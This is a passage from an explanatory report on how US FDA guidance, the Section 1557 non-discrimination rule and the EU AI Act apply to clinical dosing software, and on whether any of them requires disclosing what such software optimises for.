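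Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says the FDA expects decision support software to offer options instead of a specific directive. It also says software for time-critical decisions can still count as a device, which would probably apply to sepsis dosing. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it does not define. If the best dose depends on the patient's preferences, more than one option is presumably appropriate, so a program that shows several doses with their trade-offs is less likely to face enforcement of the device rules than one that gives only one.

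The fourth condition comes closest to requiring disclosure of the objective, since a doctor can hardly review the basis for a dose without knowing what the software maximises. But it does not mention the objective, it concerns the doctor and not the patient, and software that fails it falls under the device rules. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* reports that the discussion paper imposes no new requirements, and that recommending a drug dose is among the uses where an error could have more serious consequences.

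Under American non-discrimination law, the Section 1557 rule covers hospitals' and other providers' use of clinical decision tools that take account of race, sex, age or disability. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the rule includes both automated and non-automated tools, so even a paper dosing chart could fall under it. Providers had to comply by May 2025. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned at the time that enforcement was uncertain because of changing policy priorities, the removal of online compliance resources and a major reorganisation of the health department. The rule was still in the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile (2024) checked in February 2026. It could lead a hospital to question default ratings that differ by race, but it does not require anyone to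 reveal what the software maximises.

The European Union's AI Act will go further. It treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body, as most dosing software would. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July 27 postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. Developers will then have to design their systems so that staff can stay alert to automation bias. Annex IV of the Act also requires technical documentation to state "what the system is designed to optimise for". Regulators can demand that document, but patients have no right to see it, so a hospital that wants to tell patients what its dosing software maximises will have to ask for the formula when it buys the product.
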